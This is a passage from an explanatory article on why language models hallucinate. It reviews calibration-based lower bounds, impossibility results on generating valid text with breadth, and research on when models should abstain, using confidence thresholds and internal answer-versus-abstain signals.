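| Always answers "I don't know" | 50% | 100% | none | 0% |
| Always gives the same wrong date | 50.1% | 100% | none | 100% |

For the model that guesses evenly, the theorem's figure is within a fraction of a percentage point of the true error rate. The last two models are both as badly calibrated as possible, because each puts all its probability on a response that never appears in the training distribution, yet one never errs and the other always does. A model that gives up calibration can therefore avoid errors on facts it hasn't learned, but it won't necessarily do so.

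### Why pretraining keeps δ small

Pretraining minimises cross-entropy, the average of −log *q*(*x*) over texts *x* from the training distribution, where *q*(*x*) is the probability the model gives to *x*. This heavily penalises a model for giving low probability to text that occurs.

Suppose 70% of the training distribution lies above the cut-off, but the model gives those texts only 60% of its probability, so that δ is 10 percentage points. The model could lower its cross-entropy without learning any new facts. It would only need to multiply the probability of every text above the cut-off by the same number, slightly larger than one, and then scale all its probabilities down so that they add up to one again.

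Kalai and colleagues make the point with a derivative. If *s* is the multiplier, *P* the training distribution's share above the cut-off and *Q* the model's, then the part of the cross-entropy that depends on *s* is

−*P* log *s* + log(*sQ* + 1 − *Q*)

At *s* = 1, the slope of the cross-entropy is *Q* − *P*, and δ is the size of that slope. If δ is not zero, a small adjustment to *s* would reduce the cross-entropy, so training has not reached a minimum. The argument requires only that the model is flexible enough to approximate this adjustment.

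The cross-entropy here is an average over the whole distribution, including documents the model has never seen. A model that reproduced its training documents at random would make no errors if those documents contained none, but it would give zero probability to every new document and so fail completely at the pretraining task. A low δ is not evidence of knowledge, since a model that gives every possible text the same probability has a δ of zero.

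### Birthdays, with numbers

Kalai and colleagues get a figure for birthdays by assuming that each prompt has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of the other answers. In the training data, a prompt is sometimes followed by that answer and sometimes by an abstention, such as "I don't know."

The proof, in Kalai and colleagues' supplement to the paper, starts from the fact that training cannot depend on an answer missing from the training data. One can therefore treat that answer as drawn after training, when the classifier's labels are already fixed. Whatever those labels are, the classifier's expected misclassification rate on that prompt is exactly one half. Such prompts therefore add half their total probability to the expected overall misclassification rate. Doubling that contribution gives the full probability of meeting such a prompt, which the singleton rate estimates.

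With *N* training examples and |E| now standing for the number of wrong answers to each prompt, the result is that, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

For birthdays, 2/|E| is 2/364, or about 0.5 percentage points. The next term allows for chance variation in the sample and shrinks slowly as the sample grows. With a singleton rate of 20%, the theorem gives the following minimum error rates.

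| Training examples (*N*) | Allowance for chance | Minimum error rate, before subtracting δ |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 32.9 points | none |
| 1 million | 11.8 points | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 1.5 points | 18.0% |
| 10 billion | 0.2 points | 19.3% |

The popular claim that the model must hallucinate on "at least 20%" of birthdays is therefore true only in the limit of unlimited data, perfect calibration and a very large number of possible wrong answers. Even with unlimited data and perfect calibration, the minimum for birthdays is about 19.5%, because birthdays have too few possible wrong answers for the 2/|E| term to disappear. If the 20% refers to statements of birthdays, *N* must also count statements of birthdays, not all the documents in the training data.

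The theorem's other half shows that the approximation is still good. Kalai and colleagues describe a perfectly calibrated learner that memorises every answer it has seen. On other prompts it abstains as often as the training distribution does, and otherwise guesses at random. With 100 million examples its error rate is at most about 20.1%, so the lowest error rate a calibrated learner can have is between 18.0% and about 20.1%.

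The 20% figure is an illustration, as is Kalai and Vempala's supposition that half of all posts about lunch are one-offs. The true rate depends on the type of fact. Nearly every country's capital appears many times in the training data, so the singleton rate is close to zero and the theorem doesn't predict errors. Models do rarely get capitals wrong. An ordinary person's date of death, however, may appear only in a single obituary.

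Collecting more text does not necessarily lower the rate. Kalai and Vempala point out that in many natural collections, a constant share of items appears exactly once, even as the collection grows. Developers also remove duplicate documents, which can turn a repeated fact into a singleton.

The theorem also assumes that users ask about each person as often as that person appears in the training data. The error rate will be lower than the singleton rate suggests if users mostly ask about Einstein, and higher if they mostly ask about their neighbours.

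### Errors that a better model avoids

A model can also misclassify texts because it is poorly suited to the task, even when the training data contain everything it needs. Counting the Ds in DEEPSEEK is an example. A model receives the word as tokens, perhaps D, EEP, SEE and K, which hide the individual letters. Kalai and colleagues attribute DeepSeek-V3's wrong counts mainly to this poor fit, since DeepSeek-R1 counted correctly and probably had similar training data.

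Their clearest example is the trigram model, a type common in the 1980s and 1990s that predicts each word from the two words before it. The only valid ending for "She lost it and was completely out of" is "her mind", and the only valid ending for "He lost it and was completely out of" is "his mind". Both prompts end in "out of", so a trigram model can't tell them apart. If it continues with "her mind" 80% of the time and "his mind" the rest of the time, it is wrong on 20% of the prompts about her and 80% of the prompts about him. When the two prompts are equally common, the average error rate is 50%, whatever figure replaces 80%. More training data would not lower that rate, but a model that uses more of the preceding text can tell the prompts apart.

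Fabricated references are harder to explain. In 2023 a court fined lawyers $5,000 for submitting citations to cases a chatbot had made up, and invented articles and books became one of the best-known forms of hallucination. A real publication usually appears many times in the training data, on its author's web page and CV, in indexes, and in the references of later work, so the singleton rate for publications should be low. Kalai and Vempala accept that their theorem does not explain why models invent references, and suggest that models may lack the capacity to store so many titles alongside everything else. Kalai and colleagues also think that models may represent the information poorly, and note that a database of titles built from the same training data would be more reliable.

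This doesn't contradict the theorem, which sets a minimum and allows other causes to add errors. But it means that the part of the theory that gives a number doesn't cover some of the most notorious hallucinations. The category of poor models can include almost any error about a fact that the training data repeat, and it sets no lasting minimum, because a better model would avoid the error. The same is true of two other causes that Kalai and colleagues list. Models repeat falsehoods from their training data, and they make mistakes on prompts unlike anything in it, such as whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier.

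### An experimental test

Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, using models whose training data they could control. A "monofact" is a fact that appears once in the training data. Kalai and Vempala reviewed the paper for the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*.

The first experiments used bigram models, which choose each item based on the one before it. The facts were records from the film database IMDb, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. Miao and Kearns copied each record a random number of times and drew 10,000 records to train each model. They varied the singleton rate from 0% to 100% by changing how unevenly they copied the records. Each model then generated 10,000 records, and any that did not match a true record counted as a hallucination. The hallucination rate rose almost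 linearly with the singleton rate, from about 0% to about 50%.

A perfectly calibrated model would have had to hallucinate almost all the time at the top of that range. The lower figure is consistent with the bound because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose with the singleton rate. The experiment therefore supports the direction of the relationship more than its size. Miao and Kearns say that the coefficients varied widely with model type and data, and they treat the bound as a guide. Because bigram models see only the previous item, they can also easily attach one film's director to another film's year, much as a trigram model confuses "her" and "his". Models that looked further back hallucinated less.

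In the second set of experiments, Miao and Kearns took four small, more modern models, two from the T5 family and two versions of GPT-2, and trained them further on invented biographies. They generated 10,000 of these, each with a name, birth date, home town, college, major, job title and employer, and varied the singleton rate from 15.5% to 99.8%. Models trained on data with fewer singletons learned faster and hallucinated less. However, when the training set has a fixed size, fewer singletons also means fewer people and more repetitions of each. A model that needed several repetitions to remember anything would show the same pattern.

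The most informative test changed calibration while keeping the singleton rate fixed. Late in the training of the smallest T5 model, with a singleton rate of about 28%, Miao and Kearns repeated 5% of the examples ten times each. Miscalibration rose and the hallucination rate fell by roughly 40%. When prompted for particular facts, the model made about as many mistakes as before, though those mistakes would have kept declining slowly without the repetition. Miao and Kearns think the repetition concentrated the model's probability on facts it had learned well, so it generated uncertain ones less often.

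The bound allows this, but the result did not hold for every model. Late repetition increased hallucination in the two GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to today's chatbots. Only repetition early in training helped them, cutting their hallucination rate by 8–10%. As with the model that always gives the same wrong date, miscalibration helps only if it moves probability towards true statements.

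### How well the premises hold

Kalai and colleagues assume that the training data contain no errors. This is false, but it makes their conclusion harder to reach. They argue that if a model must make errors even when trained only on true statements, it should make more when trained on text from the real internet. They don't prove this for real data, but it is plausible, since models do repeat common misconceptions.

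The theorem about arbitrary facts also assumes that there is only one way to write each fact. A prompt can enforce this for a birthday by specifying the format, but it can't for a biography. Kalai and colleagues expect more hallucinations when a fact has many wordings. They would count a long answer as an error if it contained a single falsehood, so one wrong date in a page of true statements would count the same as a page of inventions. The earlier proof by Kalai and Vempala allows several wordings but at most one fact per document. They acknowledge that documents containing several facts might make models less likely to hallucinate, in which case their minimum would not apply.

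The general inequality is informative only when wrong answers far outnumber valid ones. A yes-or-no question has one wrong answer and at least one valid response, so |V|/|E| is at least 1 and the lower bound on the error rate is zero or negative. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate theorem for multiple-choice questions, which covers yes-or-no questions if abstaining doesn't count as valid.

The 2023 proof also assumes, more doubtfully, that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, point out that under this assumption a model could almost never make a discovery, because a discovery is a true statement missing from the training data. In science, some unseen statements are far more plausible than others. Uzunoglu and colleagues trained models to propose chemical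 formulas with given properties and DNA sequence changes with given effects, and counted how often the models exactly matched answers from after their training. Models trained on data with more singletons made more discoveries.

Their theory places these discoveries among a limited set of plausible candidates. If each candidate has a 50% chance of being true, a model that proposes them makes, on average, one discovery per hallucination. Birthdays have no such set, so the original conclusion still holds for them. For facts that follow a partial pattern, the error rate can be well below the singleton rate. Kalai and Vempala concede a similar point about people who eat the same lunch every day. The general inequality in the *Nature* paper accounts for partial patterns more easily, since a pattern that helps a model recognise true statements lowers its misclassification rate.

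The whole argument assumes that models are calibrated, and there is good evidence for this in base models. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, tested whether models are calibrated about the meaning of their answers and not just about the next token. They asked a model each question many times and used another model to group replies with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer. They took the share of replies in the largest group as the model's confidence and compared it with how often that answer was right. They tested models from four families on four sets of questions, and the largest model was more than 100 times the size of the smallest. Base models that replied in a word or a sentence were reliably well calibrated. Post-trained models were not, and neither were base models that wrote out their reasoning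 first.

Nakkiran and colleagues explain this with the same idea that Kalai and colleagues use for δ. If a model is right on only 60% of the questions where its confidence is 70%, it could reduce its cross-entropy by lowering that confidence. To do so, it must be able to predict how likely it is to give a particular answer before it starts to write, which is harder when the answer depends on a long chain of reasoning. Nakkiran and colleagues' measure of calibration differs from δ, which compares the model's output with the training distribution at one cut-off. But it would be surprising if base models that are well calibrated on trivia questions were badly calibrated in the much weaker sense that the theorem needs.

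### Why the claim stops at base models

The inequality holds for every language model, before or after post-training. Base models should have a small δ because pretraining minimises cross-entropy. Post-training has other objectives, so this reasoning no longer applies. In OpenAI's tests on multiple-choice questions, for example, GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less well calibrated after it.

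The inequality also implies that a model must have a large δ if it makes no errors about facts that nobody could have learned from its training data. Kalai and colleagues conclude that a well-behaved assistant should be poorly calibrated. Here, δ measures how far the model's output departs from the training distribution, not whether its stated confidence is accurate. An assistant that says "I don't know" whenever it has no information has a large δ, because the people who wrote the training text usually did know what they were writing about, but it can still be honest about its uncertainty.

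The claim is conditional even for base models. A base model that matched the training distribution exactly would make no errors, although Kalai and colleagues note that training one would take a prohibitive amount of data. A model trained on a realistic amount must err if it is close to calibrated and a substantial share of the facts it covers are arbitrary and rarely repeated. Kalai and Vempala had warned in their first paper that the result "should *not* be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable", because developers can use post-training to reduce hallucinations, though this makes the model somewhat less calibrated.

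However, post-training needs to do more than disturb a model's calibration. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, conclude that under the assumptions of 2023, a model can avoid hallucination entirely only by never stating anything absent from its training data. If it spreads its probability over many new statements, most will be false, because false statements vastly outnumber true ones, and if it concentrates on a few, it has no basis for choosing the true ones. This holds whether or not the model is calibrated, and however much data it was trained on. The assumptions leave out feedback about which statements are true, which Das and Srivastava suggest could let a model go beyond its training data with fewer hallucinations.

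## Proofs that avoiding falsehoods costs breadth

Das and Srivastava's conclusion applies to facts that follow no pattern. But much of language follows patterns, and a learner that picks one up can produce valid statements it has never seen. Another group of proofs concerns how much of the valid material a learner can produce if it must stop producing anything invalid.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) began this work in *Language Generation in the Limit* with a game between a learner and an adversary. A "language" is any infinite set of strings (sequences of characters), such as the set of all valid statements. The learner has a list of candidate languages, which may be infinite. The adversary secretly picks one as the true language and reveals its strings one at a time, in any order, as long as every string eventually appears. After each one, the learner outputs a string but is never told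 whether it belongs to the true language. The learner "generates in the limit" if, after a finite number of steps, every string it outputs belongs to the true language and has not already been revealed.

### Identifying a language and generating from it

In 1967 Gold studied a harder version of the game, in which the learner has to name the true language correctly every time from some point on. He proved that no learner can do this for every list, even if the candidates are quite simple. In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out exactly which lists allow it.

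A simplified version of one of Kleinberg and Mullainathan's examples uses integers in place of strings. The candidates are "0 and upwards", "−1 and upwards", "−2 and upwards" and so on, each inside the next, together with the set of all integers. The adversary reveals 0, 1, 2 and so on until the learner guesses "0 and upwards", which it must do at some point because that could be the truth. The adversary then reveals −1 and continues upwards until the learner guesses "−1 and upwards", then reveals −2, and so on forever. Every integer is eventually revealed, so the truth is the set of all integers, but the learner guesses a wrong set infinitely many times.

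Generating from the same candidates is easy because the learner can output a number larger than any it has seen, which is valid whichever candidate is true.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that a learner can generate in the limit from any countable list of candidate languages, meaning one whose items can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. A learner that always uses the first candidate that fits all the examples so far can fail. If that candidate contains the true language plus some extra strings, no valid example will ever rule it out, and the learner may produce the extra strings forever.

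They solve this by favouring smaller candidates. They call a candidate critical if it fits the examples so far and lies inside every earlier candidate on the list that also fits. Each critical candidate therefore lies inside the one before. The true language eventually becomes critical and stays critical, because any earlier candidate that lacks a valid string stops fitting once the adversary reveals that string. At step *t*, the learner outputs a string from the last critical candidate among the first *t* on the list. After enough steps, that candidate is either the true language or a subset of it, so every output from then on is valid.

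For a finite list of candidate languages, Kleinberg and Mullainathan can say in advance how many examples are enough. For an infinite list, there may be no such number, and the learner can produce any finite number of invalid strings before it stops making errors. It also cannot tell when it has reached the true language, so it keeps moving to smaller candidates. Kleinberg and Wei (2025) point out in *Density Measures for Language Generation* that its output can shrink to a vanishing fraction of the valid strings. Researchers call this narrowing mode collapse, a term first used for image generators that kept producing the same few kinds of picture.

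### Why full breadth is usually impossible

Kleinberg and Mullainathan left open whether a learner could avoid this narrowing. In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) studied the question with training strings drawn at random from the true language. They call a generator consistent if the probability that it can output anything invalid falls to zero as the training data grow. It has breadth if the probability that it can output every valid string missing from its training data rises to one. They call a lack of breadth mode collapse.

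Avoiding hallucination is easy without breadth, and so is achieving breadth if hallucination is allowed. A model that only outputs "I am a language model" never hallucinates. A generator that can output every possible string has complete breadth without any training, as *PAC Learning to Sample* (2026) notes, but it has no protection against hallucination.

Kalavasis and colleagues prove that if no learner can identify the true language from a given list, then no generator in a very general class can be both consistent and broad for that list. The class includes every model that writes one token at a time, even if it can call other software such as a code interpreter. The proof uses the fact that a program can check whether such a generator could output a given string. If a generator were consistent and broad, so that it could output exactly the valid strings, a learner could compare its possible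 outputs with each candidate language on more and more strings. This would eventually rule out each wrong candidate and identify the true language, contradicting the assumption that no learner can do so.

Suppose, for example, that the training data consists of integers and the lowest is −3. A generator that can output −4 will hallucinate if only the integers from −3 up are valid, but one that can't will lack breadth if all integers are valid.

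Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024) studied the same tension independently in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*, and later work by both groups extended the impossibility result to all generators. Kalavasis and colleagues also tried two weaker requirements. One lets the generator miss any finite number of valid strings. The other allows both omissions and hallucinations, provided the generator's range is closer to the true language than to any other candidate. Neither can be met for the lists of candidate languages where the original requirement was impossible, at least by token-by-token generators whose range eventually stops changing.

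These definitions concern what a generator can output, however rarely. A standard language model gives every token a nonzero probability unless its developers cut off the unlikely ones, so it can output any string. By these definitions it has full breadth and hallucinates, even if it produces an invalid string only once in a trillion outputs. Kalai and Vempala's theorem, by contrast, gives a minimum hallucination rate. The impossibility also depends on an infinite list of candidate languages, since Angluin's work implies that a learner can identify the true language from any finite list.

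### Settling for part of the language

Kleinberg and Wei asked what happens if the learner only has to cover a fraction of the true language. They put the language's strings in order, for example by importance, and measured the share of the first *N* that the learner eventually outputs. The lower density is roughly the share that the learner does not fall below as *N* grows. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm sometimes has a density of zero. Kleinberg and Wei first found an algorithm that always reaches at least 1/8, and then, in *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (2025), one that always reaches at least 1/2.

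No learner can guarantee more than 1/2, because the adversary can reveal about half the strings before the learner outputs them, and those don't count as the learner's own. This limit would hold even if the learner knew the true language from the start, so by this measure, avoiding invalid output doesn't reduce breadth.

An example with integers helps explain how a learner can cover a lot without knowing the truth. Suppose that each time the adversary reveals a new lowest number, the learner outputs the number just below it. Otherwise, it outputs an unseen number above the lowest. If the truth is all integers, every guess is valid, and the learner covers negative numbers as well as positive ones. If the truth is "−3 and upwards", the learner makes only one mistake, when it answers −3 with −4, because there are no new lows after that. This doesn't contradict the impossibility proof, which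 requires a single trained generator to cover everything at once, whereas density counts everything the learner outputs over an endless game.

Kleinberg and Wei also let the adversary permanently omit part of the true language, as real training data do. If the revealed part has a density of 20%, their learner's output still has a density of at least 10%.

An average can hide large gaps, however. In *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026), Kleinberg and Wei give the example of all the positive whole numbers except, for every *k*, the *k* + 1 numbers starting at 2ᵏ. This set has density 1, but its gaps grow without limit. They prove that for some lists, every learner that eventually avoids invalid output must leave arbitrarily large regions almost empty. Language models represent text as points in a space where similar texts lie close together, so a gap of this kind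 could correspond to a neglected topic or style. Their *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (November 2026) adds that when the space has two or more dimensions, the best learner for one possible truth may have to do worse on another, so a designer has to choose which possible truths to favour.

In *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) let a learner keep making errors forever, up to a fixed share of its outputs. This makes it possible to generate from some new collections of languages, but only uncountable ones, which are too large to list one by one. For every error rate above zero, they construct a collection that requires at least that rate. But allowing more hallucination doesn't always increase breadth. They also construct a collection from which a learner can generate with only finitely many errors, though at a density of zero,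 which no amount of hallucination would raise.

### Adding examples of what is false

Telling the learner what is invalid helps much more. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that if the training data include invalid strings labeled as such, a generator can be both consistent and broad for every countable list. With the integers, the learner can assume that everything is valid until it sees a number labeled invalid. If that number is −4, only four candidates remain, from "0 and upwards" to "−3 and upwards", and further valid examples settle which is true. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that labeled invalid examples also make automatic hallucination detection possible where correct examples alone do not.

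Kalavasis and colleagues take this as theoretical support for post-training, in which people can label a model's false answers. That is reasonable, but the guarantee applies in the limit of unlimited labeled examples, and developers can label only a tiny share of possible falsehoods. Feedback may also have to continue indefinitely. *Language Generation in the Limit* (2025), a later paper on noise, loss and feedback, shows that asking the adversary which strings are valid gives a learner more power only if it can ask an unlimited number of questions.

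### An auction inside the model

Michał Karpowicz of the Samsung AI Center in Warsaw derives a different trade-off in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*. He treats a model's answer as the result of an auction. The bidders are components of the model, such as attention heads, which pick out information from the preceding text. Each has private knowledge and competes to influence the answer. In the current version of the theorem, the auction should have four properties:

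- Truthfulness: each component does best by reporting its knowledge accurately, whatever the others report.
- Conservation of information: payments to and from the components, which stand for their contributions of information, add up to zero.
- Participation: no component with relevant knowledge loses by taking part.
- Optimality: the answer is the best one that the available knowledge supports.

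Karpowicz proves that no auction can have all four properties if the components' knowledge is "contested", which in the simplest case means that they all hold the same relevant fact. The proof uses the Green-Laffont theorem from economics. Truthfulness and optimality together fix each component's payment, except for an adjustment that can depend only on the other components' reports. These adjustments have to make the payments balance.

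Suppose two components both know a fact worth 1 to the answer. The adjustments must add up to 1 if at least one component reports the fact, and to 0 if neither does. Let the first component's adjustment be *a* if the second reports the fact and *a*′ if it doesn't, and define *b* and *b*′ in the same way for the second component. Then

*a* + *b* = 1, *a*′ + *b* = 1, *a* + *b*′ = 1, *a*′ + *b*′ = 0

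Adding the first and last equations gives *a* + *a*′ + *b* + *b*′ = 1, but adding the middle two gives 2 for the same sum. If the components held different facts, each worth 1, the four totals would be 2, 1, 1 and 0, and the payments could balance.

The proof assumes that a component's payoff is the value it assigns to the answer minus its payment, and that its valuations can vary smoothly with its knowledge. It also assumes that honesty must be the component's best strategy in every case. If honesty only has to be best on average, methods economists published in 1979 make the payments balance. Karpowicz also found that, with his main way of valuing answers, the conflict disappears if some available answer expresses the whole relevant truth.

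A model can break one of the four properties without hallucinating. Truthfulness here concerns what components report inside the model, so a system can have it and still output a falsehood. A system can also violate conservation and still give a correct answer. In a second proof, Karpowicz treats the components as forecasters and penalises each by −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. If two components gave that word 20% and 80%, their average penalty is 0.916, but the penalty for their combined forecast of 50% is 0.693. He counts the difference of 0.223 as an imbalance, even though the word may be correct. A third proof covers a simplified version of the design that current models use. In that version, dividing the model into components differently changes the imbalance but not the output.

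In the original 2025 version, Karpowicz claimed to explain why nobody can create a language model that doesn't hallucinate, but the paper's own example suggests otherwise. A user asks how negotiations between two countries ended, and the model has information that they were discussing a trade agreement but none about the outcome. The model can tell the user exactly what it has and what it lacks. Karpowicz called this reply truthful, agreed that it used the available knowledge, and objected only that it might seem unsatisfying. In the much more careful revised version, Karpowicz describes the theorem as conditional, not as a result about every model or every question, and says that an imbalance alone never establishes that an answer lacks factual support.

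### What an assistant has to cover

An assistant doesn't need to be able to say everything true. Someone who asks for another word for "happy" can use "glad", even if the model could never have suggested "joyful". Kleinberg and Mullainathan extend their positive result to prompts. The adversary supplies the start of a string at each step, and after some point the learner always completes it validly. The learner needs only one valid completion per prompt, so it can succeed even though covering every valid string is impossible.

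For an assistant, the more important kind of breadth is the range of questions it answers usefully. The positive result doesn't guarantee this, because a model could meet the requirement by always answering "I don't know", if that counts as a valid completion.

Omissions can also do harm. A list of drug interactions that leaves one out may be as dangerous as a list with a false entry, and a model that suggests the same plot to every novelist is a poor writing aid. But these failures differ from stating a falsehood, and a developer can reasonably accept more of one kind to get less of the other.

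The breadth proofs also do not explain why models invent birthdays. In the standard game every valid string must appear at some point, so the adversary eventually reveals each person's birthday. Until then, a cautious learner has to leave the date out, which reduces its breadth but omits nothing it could have known. A more serious loss is the valid statements that a bolder learner would have got right by following a pattern, such as −4 when every integer is valid. The proofs show that some loss of this kind is unavoidable for many lists, but they do not estimate how often it would affect a question that somebody actually asks.

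## Whether abstention removes the inevitability

The learners in the breadth proofs avoid falsehoods by leaving things out. An assistant can do the same openly by saying "I don't know". In OpenAI's post for general readers, Kalai and colleagues write that hallucinations are not inevitable "because language models can abstain when uncertain". This is true in principle, but abstention helps a general assistant only if the model can detect when it is likely to be wrong.

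### A system with a list of what it can answer

Kalai and colleagues support the claim with a system that answers from a database and a calculator and abstains on everything else. The inevitability proofs all allow such a system. The diagonal proofs make a model wrong by choosing a truth that contradicts its answers, but this system's stored answers are true in the actual world, and "I don't know" asserts nothing that could be false. The theorem about base models allows an error rate of zero if δ is large, as it is for a system that abstains so often. The breadth proofs let a learner avoid falsehoods by giving up enough valid statements, and this system gives up nearly all of them.

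The system is safe from hallucination because its designers decided in advance which questions it could answer. They checked each stored answer, and the rules of arithmetic cover every sum. The system only has to find the question in a list or recognise a sum, so it never estimates its chance of being right.

Avoiding errors by abstaining gets harder as the system becomes more useful. People word the same question in many ways, so a system that relies on stored questions has to judge whether a new one means the same as one it has stored. The answer to "What is the capital of Georgia?" depends on whether the user means the country or the American state. Some answers also go out of date, such as the name of a prime minister. A language model answers even questions that nobody anticipated. Nobody has a list of the ones it will get right, so it has to estimate each time whether its answer would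 be correct.

Deciding when to abstain is harder for a model with partial knowledge. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a question in Māori. A small model that has learned no Māori can simply abstain, but one that has learned some must estimate how likely its answer is to be correct. They add that calibration takes much less computation than accuracy, so a model need not be large to estimate how reliable its answers are.

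### When to answer

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. A machine that sorts post by reading handwritten addresses, for example, can pass an unclear envelope to a person. In 1970 C. K. Chow published what became the classic rule for when such a machine should decline to answer, though *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) traces the rule to his 1957 paper.

Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing, and abstaining costs *c*, which is between 0 and 1. If *p* is the probability that the system's best answer is right, answering costs 1 − *p* on average. The system should therefore answer when

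*p* > 1 − *c*

If the penalty for abstaining is a tenth of the penalty for an error (*c* = 0.1), the system should answer only when it is more than 90% likely to be right. This correctness threshold, *t*, is 1 − *c*.

Designers often find it hard to set a penalty for abstaining, so they may instead set a target for coverage, the share of questions the system answers, or for selective risk, the share of those answers that are wrong. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) proved in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that all three approaches lead to the same kind of rule. The system gives its best answer if the risk of error is below a cut-off and abstains if it is above. At the cut-off, it may have to answer a random share of the questions. Any other policy would withhold some answers that were safer than ones it gave, and swapping them would reduce errors without changing coverage.

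If the designer sets a target for coverage or selective risk, the system's confidence score only has to rank questions by how likely the system is to answer them correctly. The scores can all be far too high, as long as the designer chooses the cut-off by testing the system on questions with known answers. A rule based on the penalties for errors and abstentions, such as Chow's rule, needs accurate probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and abstentions when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate cut-off for each class of data. A language model might likewise need a stricter cut-off for birthdays than for capital cities.

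Chow's rule does not eliminate errors. A system that answers only when it is more than 90% likely to be right may still get almost one answer in ten wrong. If the designer raises the cut-off until no risk remains, the system can answer only questions it cannot get wrong, much like the database.

### The price of halving the errors

Suppose a model would get 700 out of 1,000 questions right if it answered them all. A confidence score sorts its answers into four bands of 250. For each band, the last three columns give the results if the model answers only the questions in that band and the bands above it.

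| Confidence | Correct | Wrong | Coverage | Selective risk | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 235 | 15 | 25% | 6% | 465 |
| High | 205 | 45 | 50% | 12% | 260 |
| Medium | 160 | 90 | 75% | 20% | 100 |
| Low | 100 | 150 | 100% | 30% | 0 |

If the model abstains on the lowest band, it makes 150 errors instead of 300 but loses 100 of its 700 correct answers, or 14%. A perfect signal would let it halve its errors without losing any correct answers. With a useless signal, it would have to withhold half of all its answers to do the same, including 350 correct ones.

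Abstaining on the lowest band halves the number of errors, but selective risk falls only from 30% to 20% because the model also gives fewer answers. To halve selective risk to 15%, the model would also have to withhold about five-sevenths of the medium band. It would then lose about 214 correct answers, or 31%. Reducing selective risk to 6% would mean losing two-thirds of the correct answers, and the model would still make 15 errors, all with high confidence.

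Researchers often use AUROC to measure how well a signal separates two groups. In this example, it is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A useless signal has an AUROC of 0.5, a perfect one has 1, and the one in the table has about 0.77.

The model could also answer the low band with a warning, such as "I'm not sure, but possibly". This would keep the 100 correct answers, and the 150 wrong ones would no longer count as hallucinations. But the user would have to check all 250 to find out which were right, and the model would still need the signal to place the warnings.

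### Signals of confidence in language models

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), at the AI company Anthropic, found early evidence that models have a useful signal. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* tested models with between 800 million and 52 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, but both accuracy and calibration fell when "none of the above" replaced one of the options. This suggests that the models had difficulty rejecting all the other answers.

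For open questions, Kadavath and colleagues had a model propose an answer and then estimate the probability that it was true. They tested this on trivia, arithmetic, word problems, code and passage completion. With examples in the prompt, the largest model could distinguish many of its correct answers from its wrong ones. It did better when it was given several of its own answers before evaluating one of them. Evaluating its own answers was harder than evaluating other text, because models tend to rate their own answers as plausible.

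They also trained models to predict, before answering a question, whether their answers would be right. A model trained this way on trivia could partly tell which mathematics and coding questions it could answer, but its probabilities on these tasks were poorly calibrated. Its predicted chance of success on trivia rose when the prompt included a relevant document, as it should.

A model that predicts whether it will answer a question correctly might only have learned which questions are hard for everyone. Kadavath and colleagues tested this with two models of similar ability but different pretraining data, and found that each model predicted its own success somewhat better than the other's. At least part of the signal therefore reflected the model's own knowledge.

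More recent work looks for the signal inside the network. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied ten assistant models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families. It used 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks that mix answerable and unanswerable questions. The unanswerable ones have no definitive answer, ask about a passage that doesn't contain the answer, or need several steps of reasoning but lack a necessary document.

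Before producing its first token, a model scores every token it might choose. Nguyen and colleagues took the highest score among tokens that would begin an answer and subtracted the highest score among those that would begin an abstention, such as "Unsure". A positive margin means the model leans towards answering. The sign of the margin matched whether the model then answered or abstained 97.6% of the time. The margin distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, ranging from 0.64 to 0.91 across models and benchmarks. Even so, the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions.

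Nguyen and colleagues looked for the parts of a model that produce the margin by attaching an adjustable gate to each attention head and to each of the processing blocks that alternate with them. A gate leaves its component's output unchanged when open and removes it when closed. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, once while pushing every gate open and once while pushing every gate shut. The components whose gates stayed open or shut despite being pushed the other way made up the "circuit", typically about 5% of the model. Components that favoured answering tended to act in earlier layers, while those that favoured abstaining acted later and were often too weak to reverse the decision.

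When the components that favour abstaining were amplified by up to three times, the models abstained about 10 percentage points more often on both unanswerable and answerable questions, so they became more cautious but no better at telling the two apart.

Nguyen and colleagues improved on the margin with a small separate network trained on each circuit component's contribution. The network chose correctly between answering and abstaining 81.4% of the time, 12.2 percentage points more often than the margin did. It abstained on only 12.7% of answerable questions, compared with 32% for the margin. On two benchmarks absent from its training, it still beat the margin by an average of 6.9 points.

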